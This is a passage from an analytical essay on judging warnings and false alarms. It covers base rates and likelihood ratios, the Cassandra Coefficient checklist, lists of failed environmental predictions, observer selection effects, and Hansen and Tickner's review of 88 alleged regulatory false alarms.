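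The agency acknowledged this gap, and Hansen and Tickner's chapter, which examines 88 alleged false alarms, was its attempt to fill it.

### Which lessons need a base rate

The best defence of *Late lessons* is that the agency was trying to teach governments how warnings get ignored, which doesn't require a base rate. Air-accident investigators can discover that a bolt had cracked without counting the flights that landed safely. Similarly, the lesson from mad cow disease is that a government should not treat a lack of evidence as reassuring if it has not looked for any, and that would hold even if every other food scare had been groundless.

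Explaining why governments are slow requires some cases in which they were fast, and the two volumes contain a few. Gee notes that regulators acted promptly on DES, vinyl chloride (a chemical used to make plastic) and the pesticide DBCP once serious evidence of harm to people appeared. For each substance, between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer, or of reduced sperm production, were enough to prompt action.

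Gee also lists barriers that he thinks explain much of the delay elsewhere, such as opposition from powerful companies and short-term thinking in politics. Testing this explanation would require checking whether those barriers were weaker where regulators moved quickly. The case studies contain at least some of the information needed for this comparison, and it would not matter that nearly all the warnings were true.

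Some of the agency's other conclusions do depend on how often warnings are wrong. *Twelve late lessons* criticizes the scientific convention of accepting a result only when chance alone would rarely produce it, typically less than one time in 20. This keeps false positives down but makes small studies miss real effects. The report argues that such a bias is not sound public policy if the missed effects are disasters, "as in most of these case studies". But most of the case studies are disasters because the editors selected them for that reason.

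Whether regulators should act on weaker evidence depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, H the harm that action would prevent if it is true, and C the cost of acting, which society pays either way. Acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* × H > C, or equivalently *p* > C / H

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of preventing it, regulators should act on any warning with more than a 5% chance of being true, even if nine out of ten such warnings are false alarms. The European Environment Agency's policy advice could therefore be correct whatever the base rate is, provided that the harms are large enough. But its case studies cannot be used to estimate *p*, and they provide little information about C. In its 2001 conclusions, the agency accepts that the right level of proof depends on the costs of being wrong in both directions. It adds that too much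 precaution can cause society to lose innovations and lines of research.

The editors also suggest that the novelty of CFCs, PCBs and MTBE, and their persistence in the environment, might have served as warning signs. Novelty is a doubtful sign on this evidence. The preface to the 2013 volume puts the number of chemicals in commercial use at 100,000, and many of them must have been novel when they appeared. We can't infer from the three that caused trouble how many of the rest were harmless. Persistence is a better reason for caution, because if a chemical takes decades to disappear, a regulator who discovers the harm late cannot undo it quickly, however unlikely the harm was at the start.

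The boldest claim is in the introduction to the 2013 volume, where the European Environment Agency says that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. The case studies cannot support this because the editors chose how many of each kind to include, so its only possible support is Hansen and Tickner's count.

### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

*Warnings* takes its theme from Cassandra, the Trojan princess in Greek myth who could foresee disasters but could not persuade anyone to believe her. The first half describes seven disasters and the people who warned of them. The disasters are Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of the Islamic State, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine, and the 2008 financial crisis.

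Clarke and Eddy derive the Cassandra Coefficient from these stories. It is a checklist of 24 factors in four groups, covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person who gives the warning and the critics. The user rates each group as low, moderate or high. Technical expertise, reliance on data, a sense of personal responsibility and even an off-putting personality count in the warner's favour. The factors for decision-makers include a full agenda and confusion over whose job it is to respond. Another factor, "initial occurrence syndrome", is the tendency to dismiss a disaster because nothing like it has happened before.

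The checklist combines the question of whether a warning is true with the question of whether people are likely to ignore it. If nobody in a ministry is responsible for a problem, the ministry will probably ignore false warnings about it as well as true ones. Such factors may help explain why officials overlooked a danger we now know was real, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a danger is real.

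Clarke and Eddy discuss failed warnings, such as Y2K and Ehrlich's population bomb, only briefly. Y2K is a difficult example because programmers repaired a great deal of software before the deadline, which may have prevented at least some of the predicted harm.

Peter McCluskey (2018), an investor, reviewed the book on the website Bayesian Investor and began with the warnings he knew most about. One of the book's heroes is an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. McCluskey objected that thousands of equally competent people say something is wrong with a particular company in order to attract attention or move share prices. He makes much of his living by judging companies, and he ignores most such warnings because the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones. He did not believe that Clarke and Eddy had found anything special about the Citigroup warning.

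McCluskey next applied the checklist to Madoff, whose fraud many finance experts had suspected without finding evidence that would justify an arrest. By his count, ten factors supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and the other six were unclear but probably did not. He rated the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so he would have given the Madoff warnings a somewhat low priority. McCluskey acknowledged that Clarke and Eddy might have scored the case differently. Still, Madoff is one of the seven cases they used to illustrate their method, so the checklist should do well on it.

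He then considered four other warnings, about al-Qaeda's plans to attack the United States in the late 1990s, underdiagnosed thyroid disease, the shortage of internet addresses, and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. He started to write detailed analyses but gave up because he kept repeating the same doubts and answering "maybe" each time. He thought it was healthy that the checklist made him less certain, but he wasn't sure Clarke and Eddy had intended this.

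McCluskey thought that Clarke and Eddy were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but that they had not managed to explain how. He also thought that the government office for unusual warnings they seem to want would be cheap enough to be worth trying.

### Why a checklist needs failures

Suppose a field has produced 10 true warnings and 1,000 false ones, and 9 of the 10 true warnings came from experts who relied on data. These figures are invented, but they roughly match what McCluskey sees in the stock market. An author who studies the ten true warnings will notice that nearly all came from data-driven experts and add this trait to the checklist. Whether it belongs there depends on how many of the 1,000 false warnings also came from such experts.

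| Share of false warnings that came from data-driven experts | Warnings that pass the test | Share of those that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 true, 900 false | 1% |
| 45% | 9 true, 450 false | 2% |
| 9% | 9 true, 90 false | 9% |

In the first row, a warning with the trait is no more likely to be true than any other warning in the field, while in the last row the trait raises the chance about ninefold. The ten successes are the same in every row, so nobody could tell these situations apart by studying the successes alone.

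The useful number is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of true warnings that have a trait divided by the share of false warnings that have it. It is 1 in the first row, 2 in the second and 10 in the third. A collection of successes gives only the numerator. To estimate the denominator, a researcher needs warnings that looked similar at the time but turned out to be wrong. As in a case-control study, these have to be comparable with the successes, so two or three famous failures such as Y2K are not enough. A project described on Grantome, a database of research grants, planned to make this comparison by searching more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973 for hallmarks that separated the true ones from the false.

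The same logic applies to a warner's personality. Clarke and Eddy count an off-putting one in the warner's favour, presumably because several of their Cassandras annoyed people. Cranks annoy people too, perhaps more often than Cassandras do, and if so the trait should count against the warner.

*Warnings* does contain one good comparison, though it is between heeded and ignored warnings, not true and false ones. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, many people apparently warned that Japan's tsunami defences were inadequate because planners had overlooked evidence of a huge tsunami in the year 869. In at least one case, the owners of a nuclear site listened and protected it adequately. The hazard and the evidence were much the same, so comparing the warners might show what makes officials listen. McCluskey was disappointed that the only difference he could find in the book was that the successful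 warner seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

### The 2017 list as a forecast

The second half of *Warnings* presents seven warnings that were current in 2017, each with a possible Cassandra. Clarke and Eddy chose these cases before anyone knew how they would end, so this half avoids one problem that affects the first. The table shows where each warning stood in December 2026.

| Warning and main warner | What has happened since | Standing |
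|---|---|---|
| A deadly pandemic for which the world is unprepared (Laurie Garrett, journalist) | COVID-19 killed millions of people from 2020 onwards | Came true |
| Artificial intelligence that humans cannot control (Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher) | AI has become far more capable, but has not taken control from humans | Undecided |
| Sea-level rise that floods major cities (James Hansen, climate scientist) | The sea has continued to rise, by a few millimetres a year | Undecided |
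| Global cooling and famine after a nuclear war (Alan Robock, climate scientist) | No nuclear war has taken place | Undecided |
| Attacks on industrial equipment through computer networks (Joseph Weiss, engineer) | Intruders reached the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, but the attack caused no catastrophe | Undecided |
| A catastrophic asteroid or comet strike (David Morrison, astronomer) | None has occurred, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid as a test | Undecided |
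| Misuse of gene editing in humans (Jennifer Doudna, biochemist) | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but wider harm to society has not appeared | Undecided |

Gene editing is the most debatable entry. If the warning was that somebody would edit human embryos irresponsibly, it came true within two years. But Clarke and Eddy open their chapter with a clone army, and nothing like that has happened. McCluskey thought this chapter's Cassandra understood the technology better than any other in the book, but found that the warnings sounded like "Hollywood fantasy".

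COVID-19 arrived less than three years after the book warned of a pandemic, but pandemics are not very rare. Influenza alone caused four in the century before 2017, beginning in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. At that rate, the chance of at least one new pandemic in any nine-year period is about 30%, so someone with no special knowledge could have made the same prediction and had a fair chance of being right. COVID-19 was much deadlier than the last three of these, so the warning is more impressive than the 30% chance alone would make it.

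McCluskey had a different complaint about the chapter. He said he would expect experts to call the preparations inadequate however good or bad they were. If so, the experts' criticism had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gave readers little information in 2018, even though the pandemic soon exposed serious failures of preparation.

On a strict count, one of the seven warnings has come true, none has proved false and six are undecided. Reporting this as a 100% success rate among the decided cases would be a mistake, because when warnings have a distant deadline or none, only the true ones can be settled early, and an early score will be too favourable. A pandemic warning can be confirmed within three years, but nine quiet years do not refute a warning about asteroids, because large impacts are thousands of years apart or more. Hansen and his colleagues wrote in 2016 of several metres of sea-level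 rise over 50 to 150 years, so their forecast cannot be proved false for decades. The final share of warnings on this list that come true could be anything from 14% (one in seven) to 100%.

Some of the entries may never be proved right or wrong. Robock warned about what would follow a nuclear war, and he could be correct even if no such war happens. If astronomers find a dangerous asteroid and a spacecraft deflects it, the lack of an impact won't make the warning a false alarm, because the deflection will have prevented the disaster.

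Knowing the outcomes of all seven cases would still reveal little about the checklist, because the sample is very small and Clarke and Eddy chose only warnings they thought worth taking seriously. Testing the Cassandra Coefficient would require scoring a larger set of current warnings, including many that rate poorly, and then checking whether the high-scoring ones come true more often.

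## Published lists of disasters that did not happen

Clarke and Eddy gave failed warnings little space, but other compilers have collected almost only failed ones. The Pessimists Archive gathers old newspaper scares about new technology. A widely copied list contains 18 environmental predictions from around the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor also tries to explain why people keep predicting the end of civilization.

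### The Pessimists Archive

Freethink credits Pessimists Archive to the writer Louis Anslow, and Jason Feifer hosted the archive's podcast. On its website, the archive describes looking back at old fears as the best antidote to new ones, and thanks supporters who back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". Some well-known investors and researchers cite it to argue against fears about AI.

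Popular articles in the Pessimists Archive newsletter cover campaigns against beepers and the Walkman, and a century of predictions that robots would soon take all the jobs. Feifer gives older examples. Philadelphia banned phonographs from a park, supposedly because they might injure people's ears, and a doctor warned in 1896 that cycling could displace a woman's uterus.

Clippings seem to be chosen because they show alarm about things readers now find ordinary, so the collection has survivorship bias. The forum post *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* gives an example of what such collections leave out: airships, which people rightly called too dangerous for mass transport.

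Ordinary things can also be deadly. Feifer's examples include a Princeton dean who complained in the 1920s that cars were eroding morals because young people could drive somewhere other than church on Sundays. That fear looks quaint today, but plenty of people in the 1920s also worried about road crashes, which now kill more than a million people a year. As with coffee, whether the warnings look wrong depends on which critics the compiler quotes.

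The archive does show that doctors and respectable journals have sometimes issued confident warnings on almost no evidence, and that established businesses attack their competitors, as the dairy industry did when it campaigned against margarine in the 1870s.

### The Earth Day lists

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, collected the Earth Day predictions in the magazine's *Earth Day, Then and Now* (2000) and concluded that the prophets of doom had been "spectacularly wrong". The economist Mark Perry took 18 predictions from Bailey's article and published them in an annual post. FEE's *18 Spectacularly Wrong Predictions* (2018) reprints the post, and Eagle Forum's *Apocalypse Not Yet* (2025) lists the same 18.

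Some of these forecasts had deadlines and were badly wrong. In 1970 Ehrlich repeated his forecast of mass starvation within a decade, this time predicting at least 100 to 200 million deaths a year. Harrison Brown, a scientist at the National Academy of Sciences, estimated that lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver would run out before 1990.

The list is less impressive as a sample. Eleven of the 18 predictions come from three people: six from Ehrlich, three from the ecologist Kenneth Watt and two from the biologist Barry Commoner. Five of the 18 are explicitly conditional. For example, the biologist George Wald predicted that civilization would end within 15 or 30 years "unless immediate action is taken", and Watt predicted that oil would run out by 2000 "if present trends continue".

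Copying has also made some entries look worse. Ehrlich wrote an imaginary history of the 1970s in which a government study of 1973 finds that young Americans can expect to live only 49 years. Bailey correctly called this a scenario, but Perry wrote that Ehrlich "warned" that life expectancy was now 49. Commoner had cited a National Research Council estimate that by 1980 sewage would need as much oxygen as all the country's rivers contained in summer. Bailey added a blunter paraphrase, that pollution would use up the rivers' oxygen, and Perry listed the paraphrase as Commoner's prediction, without the date or the source.

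At least one of the listed predictions was probably right. Ehrlich said in 1970 that air pollution would take hundreds of thousands of lives "in the next few years alone". Bailey replied that the air had become cleaner, which is true but does not answer the claim. Bailey returned to the subject in Reason's *Earth Day Turns 50* (2020), which praises the science editor John Maddox for predicting the future correctly. Maddox thought that halving American air pollution would add three to five years to life expectancy. If pollution did anything like that much damage, it killed hundreds of thousands of people within a few years in the United States alone.

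Perry's list omits correct warnings. Bailey noted in 2000 that scientists had linked DDT to thinning eggshells and the decline of several bird species, but Perry's only entry on DDT is about human life expectancy. The 2020 article quotes a handbook prepared for the first Earth Day that warned about carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect. Perry's list has nothing on warming but includes Watt's forecast of a new ice age.

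We can check the ice-age entry against a count of scientific papers. For *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched three large journal archives for papers published from 1965 to 1979 that bore on the climate of the coming decades. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. The cooling papers received only 12% of the citations. Peterson and colleagues also added papers by following up references, and they already knew that the climate had warmed, but a bias in their classification would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of six to one. Newspapers were more evenly divided. In 1975 the New York Times ran one headline about possible major cooling and another about scientists seeing a warming trend, so a compiler of clippings could have chosen either.

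In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes most environmental regulation, published a longer list compiled by Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy. The Washington Times (2019) quotes their claim that none of the apocalyptic predictions with due dates in the past had come true. In *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century*, Ebell adds Al Gore's 2009 prediction that the North Pole would be completely free of ice within five years.

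That claim depends largely on the word "apocalyptic", which excludes milder forecasts. Maddox predicted in 1972 that carbon dioxide would rise 15% by 2000 and warm the Earth's surface by about half a degree Celsius, and Bailey reports that both figures were about right. That forecast had a due date but was too mild for a list of apocalypses. The list does include a 1974 warning about the ozone layer, a hazard that the European Environment Agency includes in its own collection of early warnings that proved right.

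Bailey's own career shows how such a record can mislead. In 2000 he suggested that the atmosphere might not have warmed at all since 1979, and that concern about the climate might be fading by 2030. America's Future (2008) reports that he announced in 2005 that he had been wrong about global warming. Marginal Revolution's *Ron Bailey* (2008) quotes him explaining that he suspected ideology had led him to discount the evidence, and that he had justified this to himself by recalling how often environmentalists had been wrong before. Ehrlich's errors about famine made it reasonable to trust his forecasts less, but they were weak evidence about the work of climate scientists, who were mostly different people using different data.

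### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor is more careful about history than the compilers of lists. He first looks for periods when people did not fear that technology would destroy civilization, and finds no popular fear of this at the start of the Industrial Revolution. In the late nineteenth century intellectuals discussed the "coal question", the worry that industry would collapse when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice. The fear became popular only after the First World War, when writers and politicians began to predict that ever deadlier weapons would end civilization.

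The predicted cause has changed many times since then. After 1945 it was the explosive force of atomic bombs, then radioactive fallout, and in the 1980s nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Others expected the cause to be overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming, and the latest candidate is AI. None of these has ended civilization, and Landau-Taylor concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

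He thinks popular predictions of doom usually develop in the same way. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. This second argument is looser, and careful authors call it a model or a scenario. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the qualifications. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument.

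According to Landau-Taylor, the weak point in these predictions is the step from saying a disaster is possible to saying it will happen soon. Calculations can hide this weakness, because most readers do not ask whether the numbers in a graph have anything to do with the date of the disaster. If the deadline passes without a disaster, careful authors can say they only described a possibility, so nobody ever proves them wrong.

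His best evidence is that the fear often persists after the reasons for it are gone. When fallout turned out to spread too unevenly to kill everyone, people feared nuclear winter instead, and when rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers, people began to worry about the climate. If people believed in doom because of the arguments, we would expect at least some of them to relax when an argument failed. Reason quotes the literary critic Frank Kermode, who made a similar observation about religious prophecy in 1967, that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited".

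This argument does not really depend on counting failures. If a society would produce popular, expert-backed stories of doom whether or not it faced real danger, such a story would be about as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so its popularity would be almost no evidence of danger, and we would have to look at the evidence for the particular danger instead.

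Landau-Taylor writes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be judged apart from the general pattern, and that predictions are worth evaluating "on their technical merits". He also accepts that technology grows more destructive over time and may one day destroy civilization. He advises insisting on a complete argument, including the step from "possible" to "soon".

He included only popular cases, which is a better rule than choosing cases because they failed. He leaves out engineered pandemics, self-replicating nanomachines and particle accelerator accidents because they never caused much public anxiety. But his rule also excludes warnings of smaller-scale harm, such as those about asbestos, so the essay provides little evidence about warnings in general.

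Several of Landau-Taylor's cases are also still open, including nuclear winter, global warming and AI. He says that nuclear winter models have tested badly, partly because smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than they predicted. That is a fair objection, but the smoke did rise into the stratosphere, as the models require. The clear failures are the forecasts of mass famine and exhausted resources.

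Landau-Taylor's sequence may not separate false warnings from true ones. In 1974 chemists argued that CFCs could reach the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Journalists wrote about skin cancer, activists campaigned against spray cans, and much of the public came to believe a simplified version of the science. That looks a lot like his sequence, yet the chemists were right. Landau-Taylor would need to test his signs of a false warning on warnings that came true, just as Clarke and Eddy needed false warnings to test their signs of a true one.

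### What Baldwin got right

In November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior member of the British government, told the House of Commons to expect a war in which "European civilisation is wiped out", by air power more than by any other force. Landau-Taylor treats the speech as the most famous example of the fear that followed the First World War. The table shows four ways of scoring the prediction, using Landau-Taylor's figures for the Second World War.

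| What Baldwin is taken to have predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft will bomb cities and kill many civilians | Bombers devastated parts of London and most of central Dresden | Right |
| The next war will be a catastrophe for Europe | About 7% of Europeans died, and close to 40% in the worst-hit regions | Right |
| Aircraft will be the most destructive weapon | New weapons, including tanks and aircraft, probably caused less than 10% of the war's deaths | Wrong |
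| European civilization will end | It survived | Wrong |

Landau-Taylor uses the last test, which suits his question of whether technology destroys civilizations. He adds that the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century killed about the same share of Europeans with pikes and muskets. An official deciding in 1932 whether London needed air-raid shelters would have cared about the first test, by which Baldwin gave an excellent warning seven years in advance.

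As with Mitchell's report, the verdict on the speech depends on who scores it, and it could as easily go on a list of ignored warnings as on a list of failed ones. Hardly any warning will count as correct if the test is whether civilization ended. People who want attention also have a reason to describe a large danger as a total one. If they exaggerate the harm tenfold, their predictions will fail as stated, but a tenth of the predicted harm may still be worth preventing.

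Scoring each claim in a warning separately avoids most of this trouble. Baldwin would then have two hits and two misses, and a count of warnings about city bombing would include his first claim but not his fourth.

### Disasters that somebody prevented

The ozone layer is the clearest case of averted harm. Measurements in the early 1980s showed that ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, and the loss eventually reached up to 60%. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible.

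Science Feedback's *Scientists didn’t announce impending environmental catastrophes every decade since the 1970s* describes a 2009 study in which Newman and colleagues simulated a world without CFC regulation. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. With the treaty regulating CFCs in force, the researchers expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2050 to 2060.

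Nobody can observe the unregulated world, but we have good reasons to believe the simulation's general result. Scientists understood the chemistry and had measured the damage while it was growing. The ozone hole also stopped growing after governments restricted the chemicals, as the theory predicted. The figure for 2065 is much less certain, since it is based on the assumptions that CFC production would have kept growing for decades and that nobody would have reacted as the damage became obvious.

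Y2K is harder to judge. The basic warning was correct, because programs that stored only two digits of the year did make mistakes, and programmers missed some of them. In the last days of 1999, thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working because they could not handle dates in the coming year. In early 2000, a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

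The evidence for a much larger averted disaster is weaker. American companies and public bodies spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less and also had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the American work was unnecessary, or that the Americans could have repaired things as they broke.

The comparison with countries that prepared less for Y2K does not show that all the work was wasted. Those countries often relied less on computers, and they could install software that American firms had already corrected. Some fixes had been made in every country, so the comparison is between a lot of preparation and a little. Y2K can fairly be called a vindicated warning about faulty programs and probably a false alarm about the collapse of society, though no estimate of the harm averted is as good as the one for ozone.

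Air pollution in the United States falls in between. Columbia Climate School's *What the First Earth Day Achieved* (2020) credits the 1970 protests with helping to start a major clean-up. Bailey objects in Reason that the air was already improving. Smoke and other particles had fallen by 25% between 1960 and 1970, before the main federal law took effect. The warnings of 1970 cannot have caused that decline, but earlier ones may have. Los Angeles began controlling smog in the 1940s, and Congress passed its first Clean Air Act in 1963, so the 1960s do not show what would have happened if nobody had complained.

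Bailey's more general complaint is that prophets of doom can claim to be right whatever happens. If conditions get worse, they were right, and if conditions improve, people must have listened to them. This is a good objection to forecasters whose only evidence that a warning worked is that the disaster did not happen. If nobody acted and the harm has not come, they can still say the warning was early, so no outcome could refute their claim.

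Ehrlich cannot take credit for preventing the famine he forecast, because he knew about the new crop varieties and farming methods of the Green Revolution and predicted that they would fail. They had already nearly doubled yields in developing countries between 1965 and 1970. Denis Hayes, the chief organizer of Earth Day, ruled out any rescue when he wrote in 1970 that it was "already too late to avoid mass starvation". Wald said that prompt action could save civilization, and some action followed. But his forecast remains unproved, because nobody has shown that civilization would otherwise have ended by 2000.

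A tally can change completely depending on how it treats averted disasters. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about AI, includes a list by Will Petillo, made from memory, of four doomsday claims that many experts supported. He counts Malthusian famine as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people averted, at least for the most part. The experts were right three times out of four if averted disasters count as correct warnings, but never if they count as false alarms. Only the ozone case has a detailed estimate of the harm that action prevented, and that harm was not human extinction.

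### Predictions that nobody could survive to confirm

*Memetic Judo #1* points out that humanity can go extinct only once, and that nobody would be left to record that the last warning had been correct. Philosophers call this an *observer selection effect*, because the available evidence is limited to what somebody could be alive to collect.

Suppose people issue ten separate warnings of human extinction, each with a 20% chance of being right. Humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving all ten, but anyone who counts the warnings afterwards will find that all ten failed. They would find the same if each warning had only a 1% chance of being right, so they can't use the count by itself to distinguish the two cases. This problem also affects part of Ebell and Milloy's claim, since nobody could have written it if a prediction of extinction had come true on time.

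Survivorship bias cannot explain why most of the disasters on the lists are missing from the record, because people would have survived them. A famine that killed 100 million people a year, for example, would have left billions of witnesses. If ten warnings of disasters on that scale each had an independent 20% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 89%. The absence of any is therefore evidence that the chances were lower. Landau-Taylor's list also includes many predictions of collapse, which survivors could have recorded.

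Some forecasts of extinction can also fail visibly. Around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. If he had been right, anyone alive in 2000 would have been living in barbarism or under a world government. Neither had happened, so we can reject the forecast even though nobody could have observed extinction.

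Near misses provide another kind of evidence. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a large Soviet missile attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Officers recognized both alarms as false. These incidents show that a lack of opportunities for war was not the only reason for peace. However, they are hard to turn into a probability because we do not know what share of such incidents would lead to a launch. People may conclude that humanity was lucky or that the safeguards worked, depending on whether the mistakes or the officers' responses impress them more.

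People also disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Some argue that it is not, because we could not have observed anything else. Critics often imagine a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but can still sensibly suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The difference matters for the nuclear age, which has lasted about 80 years. Suppose that the risk of extinction was either 0.1% or 2% a year, and that both seemed equally likely at the start. Humanity would have about a 92% chance of surviving 80 years in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. On the prisoner's reasoning, survival should raise our confidence in the lower risk from 50% to about 82%. On the other view, it should stay at 50%. Even on the prisoner's reasoning, survival is weaker evidence of safety for a newer technology,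 because people have survived it for a shorter time.

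## The 88 alleged false alarms in regulation

Critics of health and environmental regulation have compiled many lists of scares they consider groundless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 such cases, compared each with the scientific evidence and accepted only four as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner updated the study for the European Environment Agency in 2013. The agency's statement that false positives are "few and far between" relies on their count.

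### How the researchers found and judged the cases

Hansen and colleagues searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and followed up the references they found. They also interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They looked for cases that somebody had already called a false alarm, so they would have missed any needless rule that nobody complained about.

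Four books supplied 51 of the 88 cases, with some cases appearing in more than one book. The largest source, with 28 cases, was Lieberman and Kwon's *Facts Versus Fears* (1998), a review of supposedly unfounded health scares. Its publisher, the American Council on Science and Health, often defends foods and chemicals against such scares. Fifteen cases came from *Junk Science Judo* (2001) by Steven Milloy, who later helped compile the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list of failed predictions. *But Is It True?* (1995) by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) by the sociologist Allan Mazur supplied seven each.

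Hansen and colleagues define a *regulatory false positive* as a case in which regulators took measures to reduce a suspected risk from an activity, and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but a decision to do more research does not.

"High confidence" means 67–95% on a scale developed for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. To judge each case, the researchers first looked for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they found no recent ones, they turned to national agencies and academies, and only then to journal articles. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers rejected the claim of a false positive unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation of the disagreement that supported the claim.

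Few cases could pass this test, because expert panels seldom say they are 70% sure a substance is harmless. They are more likely to report that they found no convincing evidence of harm and to recommend further study. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans" when Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter. Many harmless substances might therefore never meet their definition.

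Critics say that precaution leads governments to regulate risks that do not exist and to regulate minor risks too strictly. The definition covers only the first complaint, so an extremely expensive rule against a tiny but real risk would not count as a regulatory false positive.

### Six categories

The table below counts the verdicts in Hansen and Tickner's list of all 88 cases.

| Category | Cases | Example |
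|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risks | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarms | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-offs | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positives | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of the real risks, including PCBs, ozone depletion and lung cancer from secondhand smoke, are surprising to find on a list of false alarms. Acid rain is less clear-cut. Wildavsky and others had argued that it posed little or no threat to forests, crops, lakes or human health in America. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner therefore called the risk real. Their verdict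 contradicts the claim that acid rain was harmless, but it does not show how strict the controls should have been.

Most of the safety reviews that Hansen and Tickner consulted found that mobile phones were probably safe for people who had used them for less than ten years. Evidence about longer use was much scarcer, and a few small studies had found slightly more brain tumours among long-term users. The undecided group also contains genetically modified organisms, breast implants, and mad cow disease and the human illness linked to it. Including mad cow disease is odd, because the European Environment Agency's first volume had presented it as a warning that officials were wrong to neglect.

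Unregulated alarms are scares that never led to regulation. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, after studying 12 children, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of his co-authors withdrew their support for that interpretation in 2004. By then many British parents had refused the vaccine. The scare was plainly a harmful false alarm, but it does not count as a regulatory false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

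A scare can also remove a product from the market without any regulation. The alarm about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is another that led to no regulation. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Later research did not support that claim, and American women had no approved equivalent until 2013. But at least one alarm in this group was true. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, gave many women serious infections.

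In seven cases, Hansen and Tickner thought the critics of precaution had considered only some of the possible harms. For example, the critics had described America's long pause in building nuclear power stations as an overreaction to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner answered that radioactive waste and cost mattered too, and that the decline began before the accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner added that no law imposed the pause, so it could also count as an unregulated alarm. Cost explains the pause well, but it is not a risk to health or the environment.

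This category does not fit the definition very well, because the definition depends on whether an activity posed the risk that regulators originally suspected. Suppose they restrict a chemical because they fear it causes one cancer, and scientists later find that it causes only a different one. The restriction was useful, but the original warning was wrong, and a strict reader would call the case a false positive.

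A *risk-risk trade-off* occurs when reducing one risk increases another. Nitrites in cured meat can form compounds that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. American regulators considered banning nitrites in the late 1970s, but instead told bacon producers in 1978 to use less nitrite and add an ingredient that hinders the formation of the harmful compounds. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of them. Lieberman and Kwon had listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares, but Hansen and Tickner reasonably regard the outcome as sensible management of two real risks.

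### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

The best documented of the four accepted cases began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

Experts had several reasons to expect an epidemic the following winter. One theory was that major epidemics came about every eleven years, and the last three had struck in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another was that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Scientists also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. This last belief may have come from selection on the outcome. In earlier decades scientists were much more likely to discover a strain that had spread widely, and one that died out in a single army camp would probably have left no record.

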